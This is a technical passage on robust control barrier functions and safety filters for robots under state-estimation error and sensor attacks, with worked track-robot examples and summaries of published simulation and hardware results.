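The margin is too small because its constants come from the safe set, where the slope of L_g h is at most 4. Outside it, the slope is 8 at x = 1.3 and 22 at x = 2, and it keeps growing, so no constant is valid for the whole line. With α(h) = h and ε = 0.01, the state settles near 1.4 if the reading is 0.3 too low, but diverges if the reading is 0.4 too low. With the same error of 0.4, the R-CBF that Nanayakkara and colleagues used holds the state near 1.5, which is still unsafe.

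This example concerns recovery from an unsafe state. At x = 1 the input has no effect and the drift points inwards, so a state that starts in C stays there regardless of the error or the command. Only something other than the estimation error, such as a gust of wind, could put the system at 1.3. The measurement-robust theorem covers only systems that start in C, so the runaway does not contradict it.

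### Input-to-state safety

R-CBFs build on input-to-state safety, an older idea about disturbances to the command. A set C is input-to-state safe if a disturbance of limited size can push the system only into an enlarged version of C, which shrinks back to C as the disturbance goes to zero. Kolathaya and Ames (2018) adapted this idea to control barrier functions in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. They noted that in earlier work sensing errors had pushed vehicles out of narrow lanes, and that engineers usually added a buffer without a way to calculate its size.

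Their introductory example shows that ordinary safety does not imply input-to-state safety. The system is ẋ = −x + x²u, and states with x ≤ 2 are safe. With no command, the state decays towards zero from any positive value, so the system is safe. But adding a disturbance of 1 to the command at x = 2 makes the state move outwards at a speed of 2 and then grow without limit.

Kolathaya and Ames fix this with the command u = −x², which equals L_g h. For a disturbance of size d̄, this guarantees x ≤ 2 + d̄²/4, so a disturbance of 1 can push the state no further than 2.25. The guarantee is loose here, because at x = 2 the new command moves the state inwards at a speed of at least 14 even with that disturbance. Only a disturbance above 4.5 could push the state past 2, and at 4.5 the guaranteed limit is about 7.

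They call a version of this property that holds for disturbances of every size "less interesting", because a large disturbance makes the inflated set large, so the state may be far into the unsafe region.

### How a robust CBF works

An R-CBF filter uses the constraint

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ γ₁‖L_g h(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖L_g h(x̂)‖²,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers that the designer chooses. (Nanayakkara and colleagues allow a wider class of margins, of which this is their main example.) The error bound ε does not appear. The margin does not depend on the command, so the filter is still a quadratic program.

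The R-CBF margin is zero wherever L_g h is zero, so the condition at those states is the same as the ordinary CBF condition. Everywhere else, a large enough input can supply the margin. Without input limits, every CBF is therefore also an R-CBF, whereas an MR-CBF may not exist. With input limits, a designer can raise γ₁ and γ₂ only as long as the available inputs can still satisfy the condition.

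The proof uses the equivalence between an estimation error and a disturbance to the command. For a controller k, the command is

k(x̂) = k(x) + d, where d = k(x̂) − k(x).

If k has the Lipschitz constant 𝔏_k, then d is no larger than d̄ = 𝔏_k δ. The command k(x) would satisfy the R-CBF constraint at the true state. Writing y for ‖L_g h(x)‖, the actual command gives

ḣ ≥ −α(h) + γ₁y + γ₂y² − d̄y.

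If d̄ is at most γ₁, the linear margin covers the disturbance, and C is invariant. If d̄ is larger, the last three terms can be negative. They are lowest at y = (d̄ − γ₁)/(2γ₂), where their sum is −(d̄ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). The system therefore stays in the set where

h(x) ≥ α⁻¹(−(d̄ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂)).

When α(h) = h, the inflation ξ is simply (d̄ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂).

The linear term keeps the state in C for errors up to a threshold, and the quadratic term keeps the inflation of C finite for larger errors. Without the linear term, the filter has the form used for input-to-state safety, and in general it guarantees only that the state stays in an inflated set, even when the error is tiny. A filter with only the linear term has no general guarantee once the error exceeds the threshold.

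Many controllers have no Lipschitz constant that is valid everywhere. The main theorem therefore applies to a closed and bounded region that contains C. How much the command can change within this region determines two thresholds for δ. C is invariant if δ is below the lower threshold, and an inflated set inside the region is invariant if δ is between the two. Above the upper threshold, the theorem gives no guarantee for that region. In the first two cases, the system also returns to the invariant set if it starts elsewhere in the region. This is possible because the R-CBF constraint must hold at unsafe states too.

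The paper's introduction claims that solutions stay bounded at any level of uncertainty, but the theorem proves this only up to the upper threshold. A corollary removes that threshold if the controller has a Lipschitz constant valid for every state, which an R-CBF does not guarantee.

### The robot with an R-CBF

On the track ‖L_g h‖ is always 1, so the R-CBF margin is the constant γ₁ + γ₂. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 and α(h) = h, the constraint is

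u ≤ 2 − x̂ − 0.4,

the same as for the measurement-robust filter with ε = 0.4. The robot behaves identically, but the R-CBF theory also gives a guarantee for larger errors:

| Reading too low by | Furthest position the R-CBF formula allows | Position the robot approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 2.00 m | 1.80 m |
| 0.4 m | 2.05 m | 2.00 m |
| 0.7 m | 2.31 m | 2.30 m |
| 1.0 m | 2.80 m | 2.60 m |

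At an error of 0.4 metres, the measurement-robust theorem gives the stronger guarantee, which is that the robot does not pass 2 metres. The R-CBF formula is looser because it allows for the most harmful value of ‖L_g h‖, although the value for this robot is always 1. The designer's split of the margin between γ₁ and γ₂ changes the guarantee but not the robot's behaviour. With γ₁ = 0.3 and γ₂ = 0.1, the protected error rises from 0.2 to 0.3 metres, and the limit for an error of 0.7 metres rises from 2.31 to 2.40 metres.

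### The simulations

Nanayakkara and colleagues tested R-CBFs on the wheeled robot in a corridor. The state had four variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. They shifted every variable in the estimate towards zero by up to an error parameter, so the robot appeared closer to the middle of the corridor than it was. Because all four variables could be wrong at once, the total error could be almost twice the parameter.

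With the standard filter, the robot left the safe set at an error parameter of 0.1, the smallest value with a reported violation. Using only the quadratic term, with γ₂ = 1, reduced the violations but did not prevent them at 0.1 or above. With both terms, the robot stayed in the safe set up to an error that depended on γ₁ and γ₂. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, the filter was overcautious and kept the robot near the centre line at an error parameter of 0.1.

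The second test was a simulated Segway with limits on its pitch angle φ and pitch rate ω, combined in

h = 1 − (3φ² + 2φω + ω²).

With the error parameter set to 0.2, the total error across all four state variables was about 0.35, again in the direction that made the Segway look safer than it was. The standard filter let the true state leave the safe set, but the R-CBF with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 kept it inside. The filter with only the quadratic term failed to keep the state in the original safe set even when the error was small.

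Both tests used errors designed to mislead the filter, so they were more demanding than tests with random noise. But each test generated its errors by a single rule, and a different error of the same size might have been worse. The largest error at which the corridor robot stayed safe is therefore only an upper limit on what its filter can withstand. In the quadrotor comparison by Rober and colleagues, both R-CBFs with fixed strengths allowed collisions.

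### Does an R-CBF really need no error bound?

Nanayakkara and colleagues list as an advantage that neither constructing an R-CBF nor computing its commands requires a bound on the error. This is correct, since the constraint contains only γ₁ and γ₂. They also state that calculating which set is safe does require a bound.

The guarantee depends on δ, the bound on the true error. For example, the robot with γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 stays short of 2 metres if the error is at most 0.2 metres, and short of 2.31 metres if it is at most 0.7 metres. An engineer who doesn't know δ can't tell which limit applies, or whether the robot can reach the wall. The calculation also requires a bound on how quickly the command changes with the estimate.

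Choosing γ₁ and γ₂ raises the same problem earlier in the design. On the track, setting γ₁ + γ₂ = 0.4 produces the same filter as setting ε = 0.4. Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend starting with small values and increasing them until the robustness is satisfactory, but a designer can judge this only with some idea of the likely errors. Tan and colleagues, who reused the Segway values in a comparison, note that they "were tuned for the specific level of uncertainty present". Later versions adjust the values during operation.

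The practical advantage of an R-CBF is that its theory is less affected when the designer underestimates the error, because it already covers unsafe states. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that a designer could build an MR-CBF for a smaller error than the true one, but that the original MR-CBF theory gives no guarantee in that case. The calculation for exceeded bounds partly fills this gap, but only if the constants and the constraint remain valid outside C.

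### Why a stronger margin can weaken the guarantee

Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ may not strengthen the theoretical guarantee when the disturbance comes from estimation error. The disturbance is then the change in the command caused by the error, and larger values can make the command change more steeply with the estimate, so the same error produces a larger disturbance. If the disturbance came from the motors, larger values would always strengthen the guarantee.

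Suppose the robot is near the post, which has a radius of 0.5 metres, and its nominal command is to stand still. With α(h) = h, the R-CBF commands it to move away at speed γ₁ + γ₂ − h(x̂) whenever its estimated distance h(x̂) is less than γ₁ + γ₂. The direction is directly away from the post's centre, calculated from the robot's estimated position. A sideways error in that estimate rotates the direction, which changes the command more when the speed is higher.

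With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.1, the command changes by at most 1 m/s per metre of error, and the guarantee for C covers errors up to 10 centimetres. Raising γ₂ to 1 increases the push near the surface to about 1.1 m/s. The command can then change by about 2.5 m/s per metre of error, and the guarantee covers errors only up to 4 centimetres.

With errors of 10 centimetres, the robot is no less safe, because the faster push still points away from the post. The guarantee weakens because the proof assumes that every change in the command points in the worst direction. But the stronger margin does make the robot less safe when the error is very large. If the robot is at the post's surface and an error of 0.6 metres places its estimated position on the far side of the post's centre, the filter drives the robot into the post, at 0.6 m/s with the weaker margin and 1.5 m/s with the stronger one.

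### What does an inflated set mean when the boundary is a wall?

An inflated safe set contains states that the designer classified as unsafe, and the practical consequences depend on what lies beyond the original boundary. If the boundary is a lane marking with an empty hard shoulder beyond it, an inflation of 0.3 metres means that a car may drive 0.3 metres onto the shoulder. If the boundary is a wall at 2 metres, an inflated set that extends to 2.3 metres includes states that cannot occur, because the robot hits the wall first.

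In that case the position limit is useless, but the inequality behind it also limits the speed of the impact. At the wall h = 0, so α(h) = 0 and

ḣ ≥ −(δ − ε)K.

Since h is the distance to the wall, the robot cannot hit it faster than (δ − ε)K, or 0.3 m/s in this example. This limit depends on α, although the size of the inflated set does not. With α(h) = 5h, the edge of the inflated set is still at 2.3 metres, but K is 5 and the limit rises to 1.5 m/s. This is above the robot's nominal speed of 1 m/s, so the robot would hit the wall at 1 m/s, with about 11 times the kinetic energy it would have at 0.3 m/s.

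After the impact, the model ẋ = u is wrong. The robot stands against the wall at 2 metres with a reading of 1.3 metres, and the filter keeps allowing 0.3 m/s forwards. An observer that predicts the position from the commands could make the error grow further, because it would update the position as if the robot were still moving.

An inflated set can also be too large to be useful, even when all its states are possible. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested input-to-state safe filters on a full-size truck without a trailer. The truck had to keep its distance while the vehicle in front braked hard. To make the runs repeatable, they fed the controller a recording of the lead vehicle's motion. Here h was the gap to that vehicle minus the required gap, in metres.

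The standard filter repeatedly violated the required gap, because the truck's acceleration lagged behind its commands. The largest difference between the two was about 4 m/s², so the researchers assumed a disturbance bound of 4.5. They then ran a filter with an added margin three times at each of nine settings. These are four of the results:

| How the margin varies | Guaranteed minimum of h | Measured minimum of h |
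|---|---|---|
| Same strength at every distance | −253 m | −0.5 m |
| Same strength at every distance | −203 m | 1.0 m |
| Stronger when the gap is small | −7.0 m | 0.8 m |
| Stronger when the gap is small | −4.4 m | 0.4 m |

The paper describes the guarantees for a margin of constant strength as "nearly meaningless". Strengthening the margin at small gaps improved them greatly, but even the best of the nine guarantees was only that h would stay at or above −3.8 metres. The required gap between two stationary vehicles was 2 metres, so they would touch at h = −2 metres, and none of the nine guarantees rules out a collision. The filter nevertheless kept the required gap throughout the tests at five of the settings.

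A designer can make an inflated set useful by moving the boundary of C inwards until the whole inflated set is physically safe. For the robot with ε = 0.4 and a true error of up to 0.7 metres, the boundary must move from 2 to 1.7 metres. For this robot, that gives the same filter as raising ε to 0.7. Both designs require the designer to know that the error can reach 0.7 metres.

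## Can a system notice that its bound has failed, and respond?

A filter that receives only the estimate cannot detect that its bound has failed. When the robot on the track is at the wall and its reading is 0.4 metres too low, the filter receives 1.6, the same value a correct sensor would send if the robot were at 1.6 metres. Everything the filter computes from that value, including the margin h(x̂), is the same in both cases.

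*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that checks proposed commands, a fallback policy that keeps the machine safe, and a rule for overriding the command. The monitor is meant to evaluate the barrier function at the current state, but on a real machine it has to use the estimate x̂, so it can't detect an error in x̂. Detecting one requires more information, such as a second sensor's reading, a prediction from the dynamics, or a measure of how unfamiliar the input is.

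### What a contradiction can reveal

Suppose the robot has a camera and a rangefinder, each with an assumed error bound of 0.2 metres. If both bounds hold, the two readings differ by at most 0.4 metres. A larger difference proves that at least one bound has failed, but not which one. Bounds can also fail without producing a larger difference, because both sensors may be wrong in the same direction. Even if the rangefinder stays within its bound, the comparison is guaranteed to detect a camera error only above 0.6 metres, since a camera reading 0.6 metres too low and a rangefinder reading 0.2 metres too low differ by only 0.4 metres.

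A system with a single sensor can detect some errors by comparing each reading with an estimate based on a model of the motion. The observer with a gain of 2 per second had a long-run error bound of 0.10 metres and a noise bound of 0.05 metres, so each reading should be within 0.15 metres of the estimate. A sudden jump of 0.4 metres would exceed that limit. But if the sensor error grows by 0.1 metres every second, the estimate follows the readings and stays about 0.05 metres from them, so the error goes undetected even after ten seconds, when the estimate is wrong by almost a metre.

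An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Safety Filter* that statistical monitoring of individual sensors fails against intelligent attacks such as replay attacks, in which the attacker records normal readings and plays them back.

### Widening the margin for unfamiliar inputs

A neural network can make large errors on inputs unlike its training data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) widens the filter's margin in proportion to a score U(y), which should be low for familiar measurements y and high for unfamiliar ones. The paper tests two such scores.

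The first comes from a deep ensemble, a group of networks with the same design but different random starting weights. They trained five. If the networks' estimates are x̂₁ to x̂₅ and their average is x̄, the score is their variance:

U(y) = ⅕(‖x̂₁‖² + … + ‖x̂₅‖²) − ‖x̄‖².

The networks tend to give similar outputs on familiar inputs and different outputs on unfamiliar ones. The second score, SCOD (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection), needs only one trained network. It uses a compressed record of how changes to the network's weights would affect its fit to the training data. A new input gets a high score if the way weight changes would affect the network's output for that input does not match this record.

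Neither score is a distance, so Yun and Azizan convert it into an error bound with calibration data for which they know the true state. For each state variable j, they find the largest ratio of error to score,

φⱼ = max |x̂ⱼ − xⱼ| / U(y),

and set ε(y) = ‖φ‖U(y). If the robot on the track had a largest ratio of 0.1 metres per unit of score, an image with a score of 3 would get a bound of 0.3 metres. The filter then enforces the measurement-robust constraint with ε(y) in place of a fixed bound.

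The calculation resembles conformal prediction but takes the maximum instead of a quantile. Yun and Azizan explain that a conformal probability would be meaningless here, because unfamiliar inputs don't come from the calibration distribution.

They first discard calibration points whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average. In their first test, this removed about 15 percent of the data. With those points included, the ratio for distance more than doubled, and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1 to 28.3 percent. The troublesome points have a very low score but a sizeable error, meaning the network was wrong on them without appearing uncertain, which is the failure the margin needs to cover.

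### How well did the wider margin work?

The first test was a simulated F1Tenth, a small racing car. A network estimated the distance and direction of an obstacle from 1,080 laser range readings. Yun and Azizan trained it on round obstacles with radii of 0.1 to 0.5 metres, then tested it on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. On familiar obstacles, the standard filter reached the goal in every run. These are the results for the unfamiliar ones, with 1,000 runs per filter:

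| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided | Time steps with true distance in predicted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

The new margin was not a reliable error bound, as the last column shows. With SCOD, the true distance was outside the predicted range in almost 80 percent of time steps. The filter's ε(y) is only about 11 percent larger than that range, so the error probably exceeded it most of the time. The measurement-robust theorem therefore cannot explain the absence of collisions. The car must have stayed safe because other parts of the constraint were conservative or because the errors were in directions that did not endanger it.

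The ensemble had the opposite problem. Its scores for unfamiliar obstacles were often at least ten times those for familiar ones. One likely reason is that the score is a variance, so when the networks' disagreement triples, the margin grows ninefold.

The paper's parameters show why such a margin stops the car. Here h is the angle between the car's heading and the edge of the obstacle. A car that stands still and turns at its top rate of 1.5 radians per second satisfies the constraint only if

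4h(x̂) ≥ 4.6ε − 1.5.

An average familiar scan gives an ε of about 0.2, which leaves this manoeuvre available even with the obstacle's edge straight ahead. A score ten times higher gives an ε of 2, and the car would have to point about 110 degrees away from the edge for the manoeuvre to be available. The implemented filter has a slack variable, so it still sends a command when the constraint has no solution.

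In the second test, a simulated Unitree Go2 robot used camera images. The training images showed a sphere in high contrast, and the test images showed a cube in simulated fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 trials under the standard filter and in none under either version of ATOM-CBF. However, the robot had no goal to reach. The nominal controller steered it at the obstacle, so a filter that never let it move would also have prevented every collision.

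ATOM-CBF has no formal safety guarantee. It replaces the fixed ε with an assumption that the ratio of error to score is no larger on unfamiliar inputs than on the calibration data. Like the fixed bound, this assumption can fail without being detected. Five networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake. If they all overestimate the robot's distance from the track wall by 0.7 metres, their variance is zero and the margin disappears. Yun and Azizan acknowledge that safety depends on how reliably the score detects unfamiliar inputs. The slack variable and the sampled Lipschitz constants would weaken any guarantee even if ε(y) were correct.

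### Adjusting to the uncertainty that an estimator reports

Many estimators output a measure of their uncertainty. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues use this measure to set the two parameters, γ₁ and γ₂, in the R-CBF margin γ₁‖L_g h‖ + γ₂‖L_g h‖². Their filter, R-CBF-QP, takes a new bound ε from the estimator at every step.

It then draws sample states x̃ᵢ within ε of the estimate and calculates the command k that the filter would send at each one. The largest change,

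σ = max ‖k(x̃ᵢ) − k(x̂)‖,

approximates the worst disturbance that the estimation error could add to the command. According to R-CBF theory, the inflation of the safe set grows with

max{σ − γ₁, 0}² / (4γ₂),

so the filter chooses the γ₁ and γ₂ that minimise this quantity. The command k depends on both parameters, so σ does too, and there is no simple formula for the best pair. The researchers search a grid of values instead.

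For the robot on the track with α(h) = h, the smallest sufficient margin depends on the distance to the wall. Far from the wall, the robot drives at full speed at every possible position, so σ is zero and no margin is needed. Near the wall, an error of ε changes the command by ε, so γ₁ must equal ε. This is the measurement-robust filter again, with a bound that changes with the estimator's report.

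The theorem behind the method uses the largest change in the command over a whole region, but the filter uses about a hundred samples near the current estimate and may miss that change. The theorem also requires a Lipschitz continuous controller, while a grid search can make the parameters jump. Tan and colleagues add in their duality paper that even where an R-CBF guarantees only an inflated set, some other command might still protect the original set.

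### The tracked robot on a platform

Daş and colleagues tested the filter on a tracked robot that followed a winding path past two round obstacles on a raised concrete platform. The robot estimated its position with OpenVINS, which combines camera images and inertial measurements in an extended Kalman filter. For the error bound, the researchers used the 95 percent confidence interval reported by OpenVINS. Each step took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available with a grid of 80 by 80 parameter values.

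Without a margin, the robot drove off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. It stayed safe with both the fixed-parameter and adaptive versions, but was away from the reference path for 35.8 seconds with fixed parameters and 16.6 seconds with the adaptive version. A third version adjusted its margin only to the estimated distance from danger. It was safe in simulation, where the error bound was constant, but violated the safety constraint on the real robot, where the uncertainty changed over time. This is evidence for responding to the reported uncertainty, though the paper plots only one path for each filter.

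The new assumption is that the reported uncertainty is large enough. A 95 percent interval misses the true value 5 percent of the time even if the estimator's statistics are perfect. Those statistics may be wrong, because a Kalman filter computes its covariance from a noise model and a linearised model of the motion, without comparing its estimate with the true state.

Visual-inertial estimators tend to report too little uncertainty. Camera and inertial data cannot determine the robot's absolute heading, but linearisation errors can make the estimator treat it as known. *Unobservable Subspace Evolution and Alignment for Consistent Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2025) reports that a standard estimator's errors exceeded three times its reported standard deviation. A corrected version, which used the same technique as OpenVINS, did better, but its errors still exceeded that limit in some runs.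 In simulations for *FEJ-VIRO* (2022), OpenVINS's errors were sometimes too large for its reported covariance when the motion was constrained. A tracked robot on a flat platform also has constrained motion, so the problem may affect it too.

The filter has no way to detect an understated error. If the estimator of the robot on the track reports an error of 0.1 metres when the reading is 0.4 metres too low, the filter sets γ₁ to 0.1 and the robot hits the wall at 0.3 m/s. Even a correct report may not prevent a collision. In the quadrotor comparison by Rober and colleagues, the errors stayed within the stated bound, but R-CBF-QP still allowed collisions at the larger error level.

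### Finding every state the sensors allow

Filters for corrupted sensors do not assume a limit on the size of the error. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) instead assume that at most s of a system's N sensors give false readings. The attacker may know everything about the system and choose any false values, but cannot switch to different sensors during the run.

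The system is linear and moves in discrete time steps. The filter considers every group of N − s sensors in turn and looks for states that agree with all the recent readings from the group, given the known dynamics and past commands. At least one group contains only honest sensors, so the true state is always among the results. How many other states remain depends on how much redundancy the sensors provide:

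| Redundancy | Possible states |
|---|---|
| The state can be determined after removing any 2s sensors | Only the true state |
| It can be determined after removing any s sensors, but not any 2s | Finitely many |
| It cannot always be determined after removing s sensors | Possibly infinitely many |

For the robot on the track, three position sensors identify the true position if at most one is false, because the other two agree. With only two sensors, a disagreement leaves two possible positions. If the readings are 1.2 and 1.6 metres, the corresponding speed limits are 0.8 and 0.4 m/s. The filter must satisfy both, so the robot may drive at up to 0.4 m/s. For the case in the last row of the table, an attack may also be impossible to detect.

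The 2024 paper by Tan and colleagues uses the example of a vehicle moving in a plane, with two sensors for each of its two position and two velocity variables. If one of the eight sensors may be giving false readings, the paper's theorem can guarantee in advance that the vehicle will stay within a speed limit, but not within a position limit. When the two sensors for a position variable disagree by a constant amount, the velocity readings can't show which is right, because a constant offset in position does not affect velocity.

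The filter can still protect a position limit during operation if a suitable command exists at every step. In a simulation with three false sensors, the attacker generated the false readings from a fake trajectory that obeyed the vehicle's dynamics. The filter found four possible states and could not identify the true one, so it enforced the limits for all four. Both the true and fake trajectories stayed within the limits.

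### When no safe command can be assured

As with other set-based filters, different possible states may require opposite commands. Tan and colleagues prove that a single command works for all of them if inputs are unlimited and can change every safety margin independently, and if the remaining uncertainty does not affect those margins. Upper and lower limits on the same position do not meet these conditions, because moving away from one limit means moving towards the other.

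*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (2024) describes a method that runs several extended Kalman filters, each of which leaves out the sensors affected by one possible fault. If no single command suits all their estimates, the method tries to identify the faulty sensors. It compares the estimates in pairs, using further filters that leave out the sensors affected by either fault in the pair.

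The number of sensor groups also grows quickly. There are 56 ways to choose three false sensors from eight, but about 848 million ways to choose ten from 40. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by bounding the barrier condition directly, which is faster but more conservative.

### The flight study

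The 2025 flight study by Tan and colleagues added bounded noise in the reliable sensors. For each sensor group, the filter finds the state that minimises the largest mismatch with the readings. If even this mismatch exceeds the noise bound, at least one sensor in the group must be giving false readings, and the filter ignores the group. Otherwise it adds a constraint with a margin that covers every state the group allows. The filter then solves one quadratic program with all these constraints.

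The researchers tested the secure filter on a Holybro X500 quadrotor that had to stay within a square with 6-metre sides. The filter received two copies of each horizontal position and velocity, and could tolerate one false reading among the eight. The researchers altered one position signal by freezing it, adding random noise, scaling it to a quarter, or shifting it by 1.5 metres. With an ordinary filter, the drone left the square in every case except the added noise. When they switched on the secure filter, the drone returned and stayed inside.

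With the shift, the drone also kept further from the right-hand edge than necessary, as the theory predicts. A constant shift is consistent with the velocity readings, so the filter had to allow for a second possible position, 1.5 metres further to the right. A frozen position reading, by contrast, contradicts the velocity readings once the drone has moved far enough.

The test was easier than a real attack in one respect. The second set of readings was an exact duplicate of the first, so the uncorrupted signals always agreed. Two independent receivers would have had different errors, which the noise bound would have had to cover.

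Instead of assuming the error bound ε, these filters assume that the number of false sensors stays within a limit, that the model is accurate, and that the noise in the remaining sensors is bounded. The limit can be exceeded unnoticed when sensors share a cause of error. If two of the robot's three position sensors both read 0.4 metres too low, the filter rejects the correct reading and uses the wrong position. A fake radio signal could cause this kind of shared error in two satellite receivers, and fog could cause it in two cameras.

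### What stopping requires

A wider margin can leave the filter without an admissible command. Suppose the robot on the track reads 1.9 metres when an alarm raises ε from 0.05 to 0.4. The constraint now requires it to reverse at 0.3 m/s or more. If the robot can't reverse, there is no solution. But because the robot has no drift, it can stay safe by standing still, as long as it has not reached the wall. The flight study uses a similar fallback, commanding zero velocity whenever the quadratic program has no solution.

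A drone needs a correct velocity measurement to carry out that command. In the flight test, the attack altered only a copy of the readings sent to the onboard computer that ran the filter. The flight controller, which drove the motors, still received the unaltered readings. If an attacker had made the flight controller's velocity reading 0.5 m/s too low, the drone would have drifted at 0.5 m/s under the zero command. From the centre of the square, it would have crossed the edge in six seconds. The backup controller of van Wijk and colleagues has a similar limitation because it also acts on estimates.

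A moving machine also needs room to stop. A cart with speed v that brakes at a rate b, after a delay of T seconds, stops before the wall only if

2 − x ≥ vT + v²/(2b).

A cart moving at 1 m/s towards a wall at 2 metres can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs half a metre to stop. With an error bound of ε = 0.1 metres, its filter starts braking at a reading of 1.4 metres. If the reading is actually 0.4 metres too low, the cart is then at 1.8 metres and hits the wall at 0.77 m/s. Braking on an alarm at a reading of 1.3 metres reduces the impact speed only to 0.63 m/s. To prevent the collision, the alarm must come by a reading of 1.1 metres, and each tenth of a second of delay uses up another 10 centimetres.

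Yun and Azizan object that methods that switch to a fallback controller when they detect unfamiliar inputs may react too late. A margin that widens after the cart has lost the room to brake has the same problem. Before any alarm, the filter therefore needs a margin that covers the largest error its monitor can miss and the distance the machine travels before it reacts. With the camera and rangefinder, the missed error could be as large as 0.6 metres if the rangefinder's bound holds. If both sensors can fail in the same way, the missed error has no limit.
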